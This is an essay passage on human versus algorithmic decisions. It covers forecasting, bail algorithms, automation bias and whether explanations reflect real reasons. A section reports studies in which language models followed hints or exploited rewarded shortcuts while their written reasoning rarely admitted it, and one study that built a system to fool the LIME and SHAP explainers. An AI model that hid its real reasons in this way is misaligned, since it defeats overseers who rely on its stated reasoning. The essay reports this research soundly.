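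Acting on such feelings is risky. Suppose a system gives the right yes-or-no answer in 80 of 100 cases, and a reviewer reverses 20 of its answers. If the reviewer picks them at random, about 16 were right and 4 were wrong, so the number of correct answers falls from 80 to 68. The reviewer improves on the system only if more than half of the reversed answers were wrong, although only a fifth are wrong overall. A reviewer can do this without being better than the system in general, but must be good at recognising its mistakes. This gets harder as the system improves and its mistakes become rarer.

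Later research mostly supported Meehl. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Mechanical methods were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. According to a preface by Meehl, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, clinicians did better in no more than 5% of the 136 studies. About half therefore had no clear winner. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

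When a formula and clinicians are equally accurate, accuracy gives an organisation no reason to replace the clinicians, though the formula may cost less. These older studies also concerned fairly common questions about patients and similar groups, so researchers could build formulas from past cases. Defenders of human judgment can reasonably say that new ventures differ in this respect.

### Thirty ventures on Kickstarter

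Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested people and language models on a problem much like the one facing Knight's manufacturer, who has to guess what buyers will want. They used Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money towards products that do not yet exist. They chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money and had launched after the models' training data ended, so the results could not have been in that data. They collected all the forecasts between 31 October and 2 November 2025 and put them in a public archive before anyone knew the outcomes.

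The people and the models used the same summaries of about 500 words, which described each project's product, team and risks but left out its name, the money raised so far and the public's comments. Each of 19 models compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, with the order reversed the second time, and predicted which project would raise more. This made 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons per model. Each model's ranking ordered the projects by their number of wins.

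A group of 346 managers made the same comparisons, but each manager judged only three pairs, so the researchers built one ranking from all their answers. Three investors ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without any technology. The investors were MBA students or recent graduates who had worked in fields such as investment banking, consulting and venture capital.

The table compares four of the rankings with the money the projects eventually raised. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relationship. The last column shows how much the forecaster's top five projects raised, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised.

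| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers' joint ranking | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The best model clearly beat the managers' ranking. Its lead over the best investor was large but less certain, because with only 30 projects a gap of that size could be due to luck (p = 0.063). Choosing the best of 19 models after seeing their scores also overstates its accuracy. But several other models scored above 0.60, so the result does not depend on one model scoring well by chance. When the researchers tested the models on another 26 projects, the correlations were somewhat lower, and the GPT-5 models and Gemini 2.5 Pro were again among the best.

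The managers' ranking was little better than chance overall, yet backing their top five would have been a much better choice than following the best investor. The managers mixed up the mediocre projects but recognised most of the big successes. One project raised $481,926, about two fifths of the top five's total, so the last column depends heavily on whether a forecaster picked it. Still, the managers' score shows that a forecaster can be bad at ranking projects in general but good at identifying the ones that raise the most money.

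When the researchers combined the best investor's ranking with the best model's, the correlation was 0.67, lower than the model's 0.74 alone. They combined the rankings only in their analysis, and the investor never saw, questioned or changed the model's forecast. The experiment therefore shows only that averaging a strong forecast with a weaker one can make it less accurate.

Csaszar and colleagues accept that Kickstarter is just one setting, with quick results and an outcome that anyone can measure. A project can raise a lot of money and never deliver its product. Kickstarter has also hosted many earlier campaigns, so each project belongs to a group of similar cases and is less uncertain in Knight's sense than a new kind of business.

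Giving everyone the same information made the comparison fair, but it removed an advantage investors may normally have, because they can meet the founder or telephone a supplier. The experiment is good evidence against the claim that experienced people judge a new venture from a written page better than a machine does, but it does not test whether people can find useful information that the page leaves out.

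### Forecasting tournaments

Tournaments test forecasters on a much wider range of questions. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks people and AI systems to give probabilities for future events and scores their forecasts when the results are known. On 5 September 2026 an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

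According to the article, the cup does not necessarily attract the world's best human forecasters, and its questions look only about four months ahead. Before the cup ended, a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies made a similar point in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), comparing results from such tournaments to exhibition matches.

Metaculus ran a stricter comparison in early 2026, in which ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions as the leading AI systems. The researchers combined each side's answers into a team forecast. The professionals won by an average of 1.25 points per question, a gap that could be due to chance. They had won the previous tournament, in 2025, by 20 points. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every AI system individually.

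In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Parity is likely but not certain, because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would do on newer questions. The results make it hard to argue that people in general are better than these systems at short-range questions with clear answers, since few loan officers or managers forecast as well as superforecasters.

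A decision-maker usually needs a harder kind of forecast, one that predicts what will happen if they choose one option instead of another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with the institute's researchers, describes such conditional forecasts as a weakness of AI. In the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on these forecasts than on ordinary questions. The doctor in the treatment example needs to know how much treatment would change the patient's chance of recovery, not just whether the patient will recover. Researchers also know little about how well AI predicts events decades away.

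The same article says that top human and AI forecasters have both repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which is a serious weakness when the past has become a poor guide.

### People whose outcomes nobody sees

Comparing people and machines in real institutions is harder than running a tournament, because the decision often determines which outcomes researchers can see. If a bail judge releases a defendant until trial, researchers can find out whether the defendant missed a court date or was arrested again, but if the judge jails the defendant, nobody can know what the defendant would have done at home. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes this as the selective labels problem. Banks have it too, since an applicant who gets no loan can't repay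 it or default.

A fair comparison of judges and algorithms requires knowing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and those outcomes are missing. When an algorithm would release someone whom a judge jailed, the algorithm may be right, or the judge may know something that the court's data do not contain, such as a threat against a witness. A researcher who assumes that this defendant would behave like released defendants with the same record is assuming that judges never notice relevant facts missing from the data.

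Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a way round part of the problem using data from New York City. Courts there assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The comparison then works as follows:

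1. Start with the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose later behaviour is known.
2. Let the algorithm jail the 10 it considers riskiest.
3. Compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80.

Every outcome in this comparison is known. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 get into trouble, it did better than the strict judge at choosing the extra people to jail.

In New York, the algorithm did choose better than the judges. Kleinberg and colleagues then ran a broader simulation, which required estimating how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. It suggested that the algorithm could reduce crime, including missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Judges might have been trying to prevent something else, such as violence, so the researchers checked different types of crime and found gains in those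 too. A key problem seemed to be that judges treated noise as useful information.

This was a simulation of replacing judges with an algorithm. Most courts that use an algorithm leave the decision to the judge, so the practical question is whether judges improve on its recommendations.

### What happens when people override a system

*Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, covers 15 firms that introduced a hiring test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire a yellow applicant ahead of a green one. New employees stayed about 15% longer once firms used the test. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. How long people stay is only part of what makes them good employees, but replacing them in these jobs was expensive.

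Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large city on the US East Coast. Each judge received a report with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant. Judges overrode about 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so a judge did not look inaccurate just for being lenient.

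Selective labels made even this comparison difficult. Depending on what the researchers assumed about the jailed defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. They narrowed this range by using the near-random assignment of judges to estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved. They estimated that overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and that nearly 70% would have done better to choose their overrides by tossing a coin.

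The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and overrode the algorithm about as often for defendants who looked similar in the data. But they made better use of private information (facts the judge has and the algorithm doesn't use). In a survey, these judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After a defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent offence, they jailed more of the low-risk defendants who came before them next.

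These judges usually decided from the report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Much of the information that they used and the algorithm did not was therefore printed on the same page as the risk score, and a later version of the algorithm could use some of it. The best judges were less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but their CVs did not otherwise distinguish them. To identify them, the court would have needed years of results and a careful statistical analysis.

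Angelova and colleagues also review research on doctors, with similarly mixed results. In one study, most departures from the guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat were not justified by differences between patients. In another, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other people did. This may be because they knew more, but there are other possible reasons, so the study is weak evidence for overrides.

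Better evidence that people can notice a system's mistakes comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Child-welfare workers there answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide whether to investigate. A technical fault sometimes made the software display the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used this fault as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) and found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

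The workers did not know about the fault, but they had heard the call and could look at the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit the case. The researchers could identify a wrong score by recalculating it, but this did not show whether a child was in danger. The study therefore shows that people can catch a faulty calculation, but not that they judge better than a system working properly.

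People may also follow or reject advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the underlying predictions stayed the same. Albright argues that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging for the judge, who can share the blame. The advice may therefore make a judge feel safe enough to release someone, which is the opposite of a defensive decision.

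Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that answering to voters made judges up for re-election follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. The judges returned to normal soon afterwards. The temporary increase hardly changed defendants' misconduct rates.

### Automation bias and human-AI teams

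Human reviewers can fail to correct a system's errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output when other evidence suggests it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the system gave no warning. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

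People can also trust a system too little. Too much trust and too little both help to explain the results of *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

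The result depended heavily on who was better at the task to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One set of experiments, which used the same design for different tasks, illustrates the difference:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
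|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. Someone who can identify birds will notice when the AI confuses two species, but a person who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a reviewer helps only by picking out answers that are probably wrong.

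Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small human checks on their work. Still, the two analyses used almost entirely different studies, so the pattern is less likely to be an accident.

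Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This was only a correlation, but it suggests that having a person check everything a better system does may be a poor use of that person.

The Swedish MASAI trial compared AI-supported breast cancer screening with ordinary screening in more than 105,000 women. Two radiologists normally read every scan. In the AI-supported group, software sorted the scans by risk, then one radiologist read most scans and two read the riskiest. In results published in 2025, screening detected 338 cancers in the AI-supported group and 262 in the ordinary group, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI-supported group. The trial didn't test AI alone, so it cannot show how much accuracy the radiologists added.

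Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reversed the usual roles by having clinicians make the decisions and an AI system check their notes and warn them about possible mistakes. In a 2025 study with OpenAI of nearly 40,000 visits, independent doctors found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the system. OpenAI had an interest in the result, and the doctors judged written records instead of examining patients. But the arrangement is sensible, because the person does not have to find rare mistakes in the work of a system that is usually right.

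Governments have mostly done the opposite and relied on people to oversee algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the legal and technology scholar Ben Green, examines 41 policies that call for this oversight. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to provide it. He also thought the policies do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty system and then blame the front-line worker who failed to correct it.

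Green would require the agency to show beforehand, with evidence the public can examine, that the system is suitable and that the proposed form of oversight works. This seems right for most cases, though his conclusion about people's abilities is too broad to fit the Allegheny workers or the best tenth of the bail judges. Testing the oversight would show whether an agency has reviewers like them. Legal duties to provide human review, such as those in the EU, would then come with some evidence that the review changes the right decisions.

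### What makes an override useful

Useful overrides differ from harmful ones most clearly in drawing on relevant information the system lacks. The best bail judges used facts about defendants' health and money, and the Allegheny workers had heard the call. Angelova and colleagues report a similar result for radiologists, whose decisions improved on average with AI predictions only when they also had contextual information about the patient. A reviewer who has only the system's information has to interpret it better than the system does, and the evidence since Meehl gives little reason to expect that.

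Reviewers also need time to use what they know, although there is less evidence for this. In a 2022 experiment by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues, people were less likely to accept a wrong AI recommendation when they had longer to consider it. But the extra time was only seconds, so we can infer little from it about how many cases a bail judge or loan officer can handle in a day. A judge who asks no questions in a five-minute hearing is unlikely to learn anything new.

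Finally, reviewers need feedback to learn which of their exceptions were justified. Selective labels make this difficult for them as well as for researchers. A judge may read in the newspaper about a dangerous defendant they released, but never finds out that a defendant they jailed was harmless. This one-sided feedback can make judges stricter without making them more accurate. A bank can partly avoid the problem by lending to a small random sample of applicants just below its cut-off and seeing who repays, but a court could hardly release defendants it considers dangerous just to learn from the results.

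In Marta's case, the loan officer can read her foreign loan statements, which the software cannot, but has no feedback yet on how well such records predict repayment. If the bank records each of these overrides and what happened to the loan, it may eventually have a few hundred similar cases. It can then add foreign records to the software, and the officer will no longer have an advantage with applicants like Marta. The officer will still be useful when other kinds of evidence appear that the software cannot read.

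### Why the more accurate decider need not have authority

These comparisons all require someone to choose what counts as a good result. Csaszar and colleagues chose money raised, and the bail researchers chose misconduct before trial. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that people often make a stronger AI's results worse, but it limits this conclusion to decisions that researchers can evaluate. No one can measure in the same way whether a judge's sentence was merciful enough.

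Even with an agreed measure of accuracy, people still have to decide how to use more accurate predictions. The algorithm in New York could be used to reduce crime with the same number of people in jail, or to jail far fewer people with the same amount of crime. Choosing between these options requires someone with authority to decide how many nights in jail are worth one prevented offence, which a better prediction cannot determine.

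Skill at predicting does not give anyone the right to decide. A court clerk who predicted misconduct better than the judge would not become the judge. The judge should probably listen to the clerk, but the law gives the judge the power to jail people and the duty to hear them and give reasons, and a higher court can overturn the judge's decision.

The evidence on accuracy limits which arguments a defender of human authority can use. Letting judges override an algorithm on the grounds that they will catch its mistakes relies on a factual claim, which was false for nine in ten judges in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied. The city could instead argue that defendants are entitled to have a person decide and answer for the decision. That is a respectable reason, but the city would then have to tell its residents that it is accepting about 15% more misconduct.

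## Tests of whether explanations give the real reasons

A city that keeps bail decisions with judges so that somebody can answer for them relies on the judges to know why they decided as they did. Cox's imaginary judge remembers his coin toss and chooses to hide it, so his case does not test that assumption. The harder case is a person who sincerely tries to give the real reasons and gets them wrong.

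One test of explanations works for both people and machines. If a loan officer says she refused an applicant because of his debts, she should accept the same applicant with smaller debts. Changing something she did not mention, such as his accent, should not change her decision. In most experiments, researchers check for unmentioned influences by adding one, seeing whether choices shift, and then checking whether the explanations mention it.

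### Influences that people did not notice

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

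In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words before a word association task. Those who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students could remember the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

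People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with a general theory of what would plausibly influence anyone, which an outsider could apply equally well.

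These experiments do not show that people are always wrong about their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, and they accepted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also thought people would often be right when the real cause was noticeable and plausible. Critics soon objected that some of the research used unsuitable statistical tests. The stockings were also identical, so shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair, which makes their choice an odd test of whether people know their reasons.

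### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The stocking experiment shows that position influenced the group, but not which shoppers it influenced. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individuals who gave reasons that could not have been the real ones. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

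People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting those they mentioned in interviews afterwards, they detected no more than 26%. Raters found the explanations for swapped photographs as confident, detailed and emotional as those for photographs that weren't swapped. Some people praised a feature that only the rejected face had. Others described the face they had chosen, so not every explanation was invented. Johansson and colleagues called the effect "choice blindness". *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports a similar result from Singapore, where people noticed 16.9% of swaps at the time.

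The main criticism is that people may notice a swap and not mention it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, repeated the experiment on a computer with 41 participants, who chose between photographs and were shown the wrong one eight times. Participants reported 56% of the swaps immediately. After the researchers revealed the trick and showed them all the pairs, they correctly picked out 83% of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils had also widened at unreported swaps, which suggests surprise.

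A person's pupils can react without the person being aware of anything, and people may find it easier to spot a swap once they know that swaps took place. There is also evidence against the idea that people were only being polite. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the original experiment had ruled this out, and Vogel, in a thesis at Lund University, found that people still missed false feedback when told to look for it. The low detection rate of 2005 therefore probably understates how much people notice, but some of the failures to notice seem to be real.

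The criticism offers a forum little reassurance. Ten people in the Grassi experiment reported no swap at the time, and eight of them later said they had made up reasons for the photograph in front of them. If they remembered correctly, they knew their real choice and still gave a plausible explanation for the other one, mostly because they thought it was part of the experiment. A trainee who believes a hospital inquiry expects a particular story might do the same.

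People can also miss a swap and still know their original opinion. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, secretly changed people's ratings of faces by three points on a ten-point scale. People missed about 41% of the changes, but when the researchers told them about the trick and asked for their original ratings, they gave the altered rating in only 3% of cases. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, consider the possibility that people who defend the swapped option have changed their minds without realising it. Their reasons for the new choice would then be sincere, but a forum would still get the wrong account of the original choice.

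Good questioning may help. In *A first person access*, Petitmengin and colleagues had an expert interviewer guide some people through describing their choice, and these people detected 80% of the swaps. But the interviewer asked about a choice made moments earlier, while most inquiries take place weeks or years after the decision.

### What people do know about their choices

The best recent evidence is more favourable to people's explanations of their own choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic, which the researchers varied between choices. They estimated from the choices how much weight each person gave to each attribute, and compared this with the weight the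 person reported. This is close to testing whether changing a stated reason changes the decision.

The correlation between reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the people choosing homes used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations for the rest were still 0.75 and 0.82. Decision scientists who had read a description of the homes task predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average.

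People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified the right method, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

Nisbett and Wilson suggested that an outsider could explain a person's choice as well as the person could. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The people who chose described how much weight they had given each factor much better than the observers did. They seem to have known something about their reasons that was not visible in their behaviour.

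The two bodies of evidence are compatible because the experiments tested different things. The people choosing homes could see all nine attributes and knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose. Nobody asked them whether a home's position on the screen had influenced them. A loan officer who reads income, debt and credit history from a form is in a similar position, and can probably say fairly accurately which mattered most. She is much less likely to know whether the previous applicant affected her decision. The bail judges who became stricter after a released defendant committed a violent offence may have been sincere if they gave other reasons.

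### Three ways to explain a machine's decision

Researchers explain a machine's decision in three main ways. They can use a model simple enough to read, calculate how much each input contributed to the result, or describe a change that would have produced a different result. The last is a counterfactual explanation, such as "with €3,000 more in income you would have been accepted".

Suppose a bank subtracts half of an applicant's debts from their annual income and lends only if the result is at least €25,000. Jonas earns €27,000 and owes €10,000. His result is €27,000 − €5,000 = €22,000, so the bank refuses him.

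This rule is simple enough for anyone to read and check by hand, and the explanation is aligned because the bank describes the same rule it used to make the decision. Jonas can't learn from it why the bank counts half of his debts and not a third. He would have to ask the people who wrote the rule. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes afterwards. That is good advice for a loan decision based on a few facts, but it is harder to follow for a scan with millions of pixels.

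The counterfactual about income is also true. With €30,000 in income, Jonas would have reached exactly €25,000. But so are these:

- With €6,000 less debt, he would have been accepted (27,000 − 2,000 = 25,000).
- With €2,000 more income and €2,000 less debt, he would have been accepted (29,000 − 4,000 = 25,000).
- With €1,000 more income and €4,000 less debt, he would have been accepted (28,000 − 3,000 = 25,000).

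There are infinitely many more counterfactuals, because any combination works if the extra income plus half the reduction in debt comes to €3,000. A counterfactual can therefore pass the test of changing the stated reason and still not be the whole explanation or the most useful one. If Jonas has savings, he could pay off his debt this week, but a higher salary might take years.

A bank could also pick the least embarrassing counterfactual. Suppose it requires an income of only €22,000 from applicants who live in a richer district. Jonas would have been accepted if he lived there, but the bank could truthfully tell him that he would have been accepted with a higher income and not mention his address.

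### When contribution scores disagree

A contribution score divides the result among the inputs. It needs a point of comparison, because an income can lower a result only relative to some other income. The table uses the bank's original rule and compares Jonas with two groups. Each contribution is how much the result changes when his income or debt is used instead of the group's.

| Compared with | Their income | Their debt | Contribution of Jonas's income | Contribution of Jonas's debt |
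|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant | €35,000 | €4,000 | −€8,000 | −€3,000 |
| People who only just passed | €28,000 | €6,000 | −€1,000 | −€2,000 |

If we compare Jonas with the average applicant, he was refused mainly because of his income, but if we compare him with people who only just passed, his debt mattered more. These explanations differ even though both calculations are correct and the rule is completely known. With a complex model, explanation methods also differ in other ways, such as how they choose the artificial cases they use to probe it.

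Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six widely used explanation methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). The methods often gave different answers about which inputs mattered most, and even about whether an input had raised or lowered the result. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had met this problem in their own work, and there was no agreed way to resolve it. An organisation can therefore pick whichever respectable method gives the explanation it prefers.

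Someone can also deceive these methods on purpose. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built a system that predicted reoffending from race. LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods, feed a system many slightly altered cases, which tend to look artificial. The system detected such cases and applied a harmless rule based on an irrelevant input, so the methods attributed its predictions to that input. An auditor who had tested the system on realistic cases that differed only in race would have discovered the deception.

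### Hints in questions to language models

Many language models now write out a chain of thought, a series of steps that leads up to the answer. This looks like the aligned explanation that critics of machines want. To find out whether it is one, researchers use a method much like the stocking experiment:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
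3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to A.
4. They check whether the written reasoning mentions relying on the hint.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) with six kinds of hint, including answers hidden in the data attached to a question. When a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives the range as 1–20%, which fits many of the individual settings better than it fits these averages. Reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space did not cause the omissions.

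Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where choosing a hinted wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to choose the hinted answer almost every time, but in five of the six settings their reasoning mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases. A hospital that reads such reasoning to check whether its software takes shortcuts could miss nearly all of them.

Newer measurements vary widely. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models that anyone can download and found that their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Training method predicted a model's rate better than size did. These figures do not show that models have improved since 2025, because the models and questions were different. The rate also depends on the classifier, the method that decides whether reasoning counts as acknowledging the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness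 Depends on How You Measure* (2026) makes this point in its title. For example, "The professor suggests A, but I will check" mentions the hint but doesn't say that it determined the answer.

Researchers can also edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* describes earlier work on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If inserting a serious mistake into a step doesn't change the answer, the answer probably did not depend on that step. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 experiment in which steps stopped influencing the answer about 70–85% of the way through the reasoning. It also cites evidence that training a model only to get correct answers can make its reasoning 10–14 points less faithful without reducing its accuracy.

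Other results are more encouraging. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, argued in a 2025 blog post that reasoning can be very informative even when it is not fully faithful. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it, but a difficult task may force it to work through the steps in writing. In 2026, Harry Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations from 18 leading models helped an observer predict each model's answers to altered questions. The explanations helped, and they helped more than those written by other models. Similarly, the people in the experiment by Morris and colleagues knew more than their observers. But 5% to 15% of the models' explanations were badly misleading.

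In September 2026 OpenAI reported that written reasoning had become a less reliable record of how its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, reaches its answers. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of tests of whether written reasoning is faithful, and Anthropic and OpenAI measure faithfulness in different ways. A hospital choosing between their models therefore can't simply compare the published figures.

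The experiments differ too much for these rates to be compared fairly with the human ones. The models' hints were part of the question and openly pointed to an answer, while the shoppers had no reason to think about position. But the experiments do show that both people and language models can give a fluent explanation that leaves out something that changed their decision. The reader who replied to Masley was right that a model's explanation may not match its computation, but wrong to assume that drivers reliably describe their actual thinking.

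### Is it fair to ask more of machines?

John Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), argue that people apply a double standard by demanding more explanation from machines than from humans. A judge gives reasons in terms of facts, aims and principles, and a higher court accepts these as an explanation even though the mental processes behind them are hidden. Critics of machines often demand an account of the machine's inner workings, which may be impossible to provide. Zerilli and colleagues think that machines should only have to give the kind of reasons that people give.

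In *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard, arguing that in some kinds of situation people should demand more transparency from algorithms than from humans. Automated transport is one of their main examples. If a driverless car hits a cyclist, "it braked late because it took the cyclist for a shadow" is the kind of reason a human driver might give. But engineers also need to know which part of the system caused the mistake, because the same software may be running in thousands of other cars.

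Zerilli and colleagues are right to reject the claim that machines must stay out of uncertain decisions because they cannot give their real reasons. If that disqualifies a language model, it also disqualifies many people, and the same standard has to apply to both. Günther and Kasirzadeh are more convincing about what to require of a machine once an organisation uses it. An unnoticed bias in a bank's software affects all the bank's applicants, not just those seen by one loan officer. People also have a lifetime's experience of how other people go wrong when tired or angry, and much less of how software goes wrong. A machine can also easily meet some demands that would be impossible for a person.

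### What a forum can use instead

A forum does not always need to know which reasons produced a decision. A doctor who can show that the evidence supported her decision meets the peer standard, even if she acted from habit. Software can meet the same standard. A bank could use a model that nobody understands to refuse Jonas, then show that his debts were too high for his income by any sensible measure. But the bank must not present this as the model's reason, and the law in Europe and the United States would still require it to explain how it actually made the decision.

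A good justification is not enough when the forum suspects discrimination. A loan officer may have a sound reason for every refusal but overlook the same weakness in applicants she likes, and each file would look fine by itself. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges departed from identical risk scores in racially patterned ways. The pattern was visible only in the combined data, and the judges did not have to record their reasons in a form that would let someone assess a single decision.

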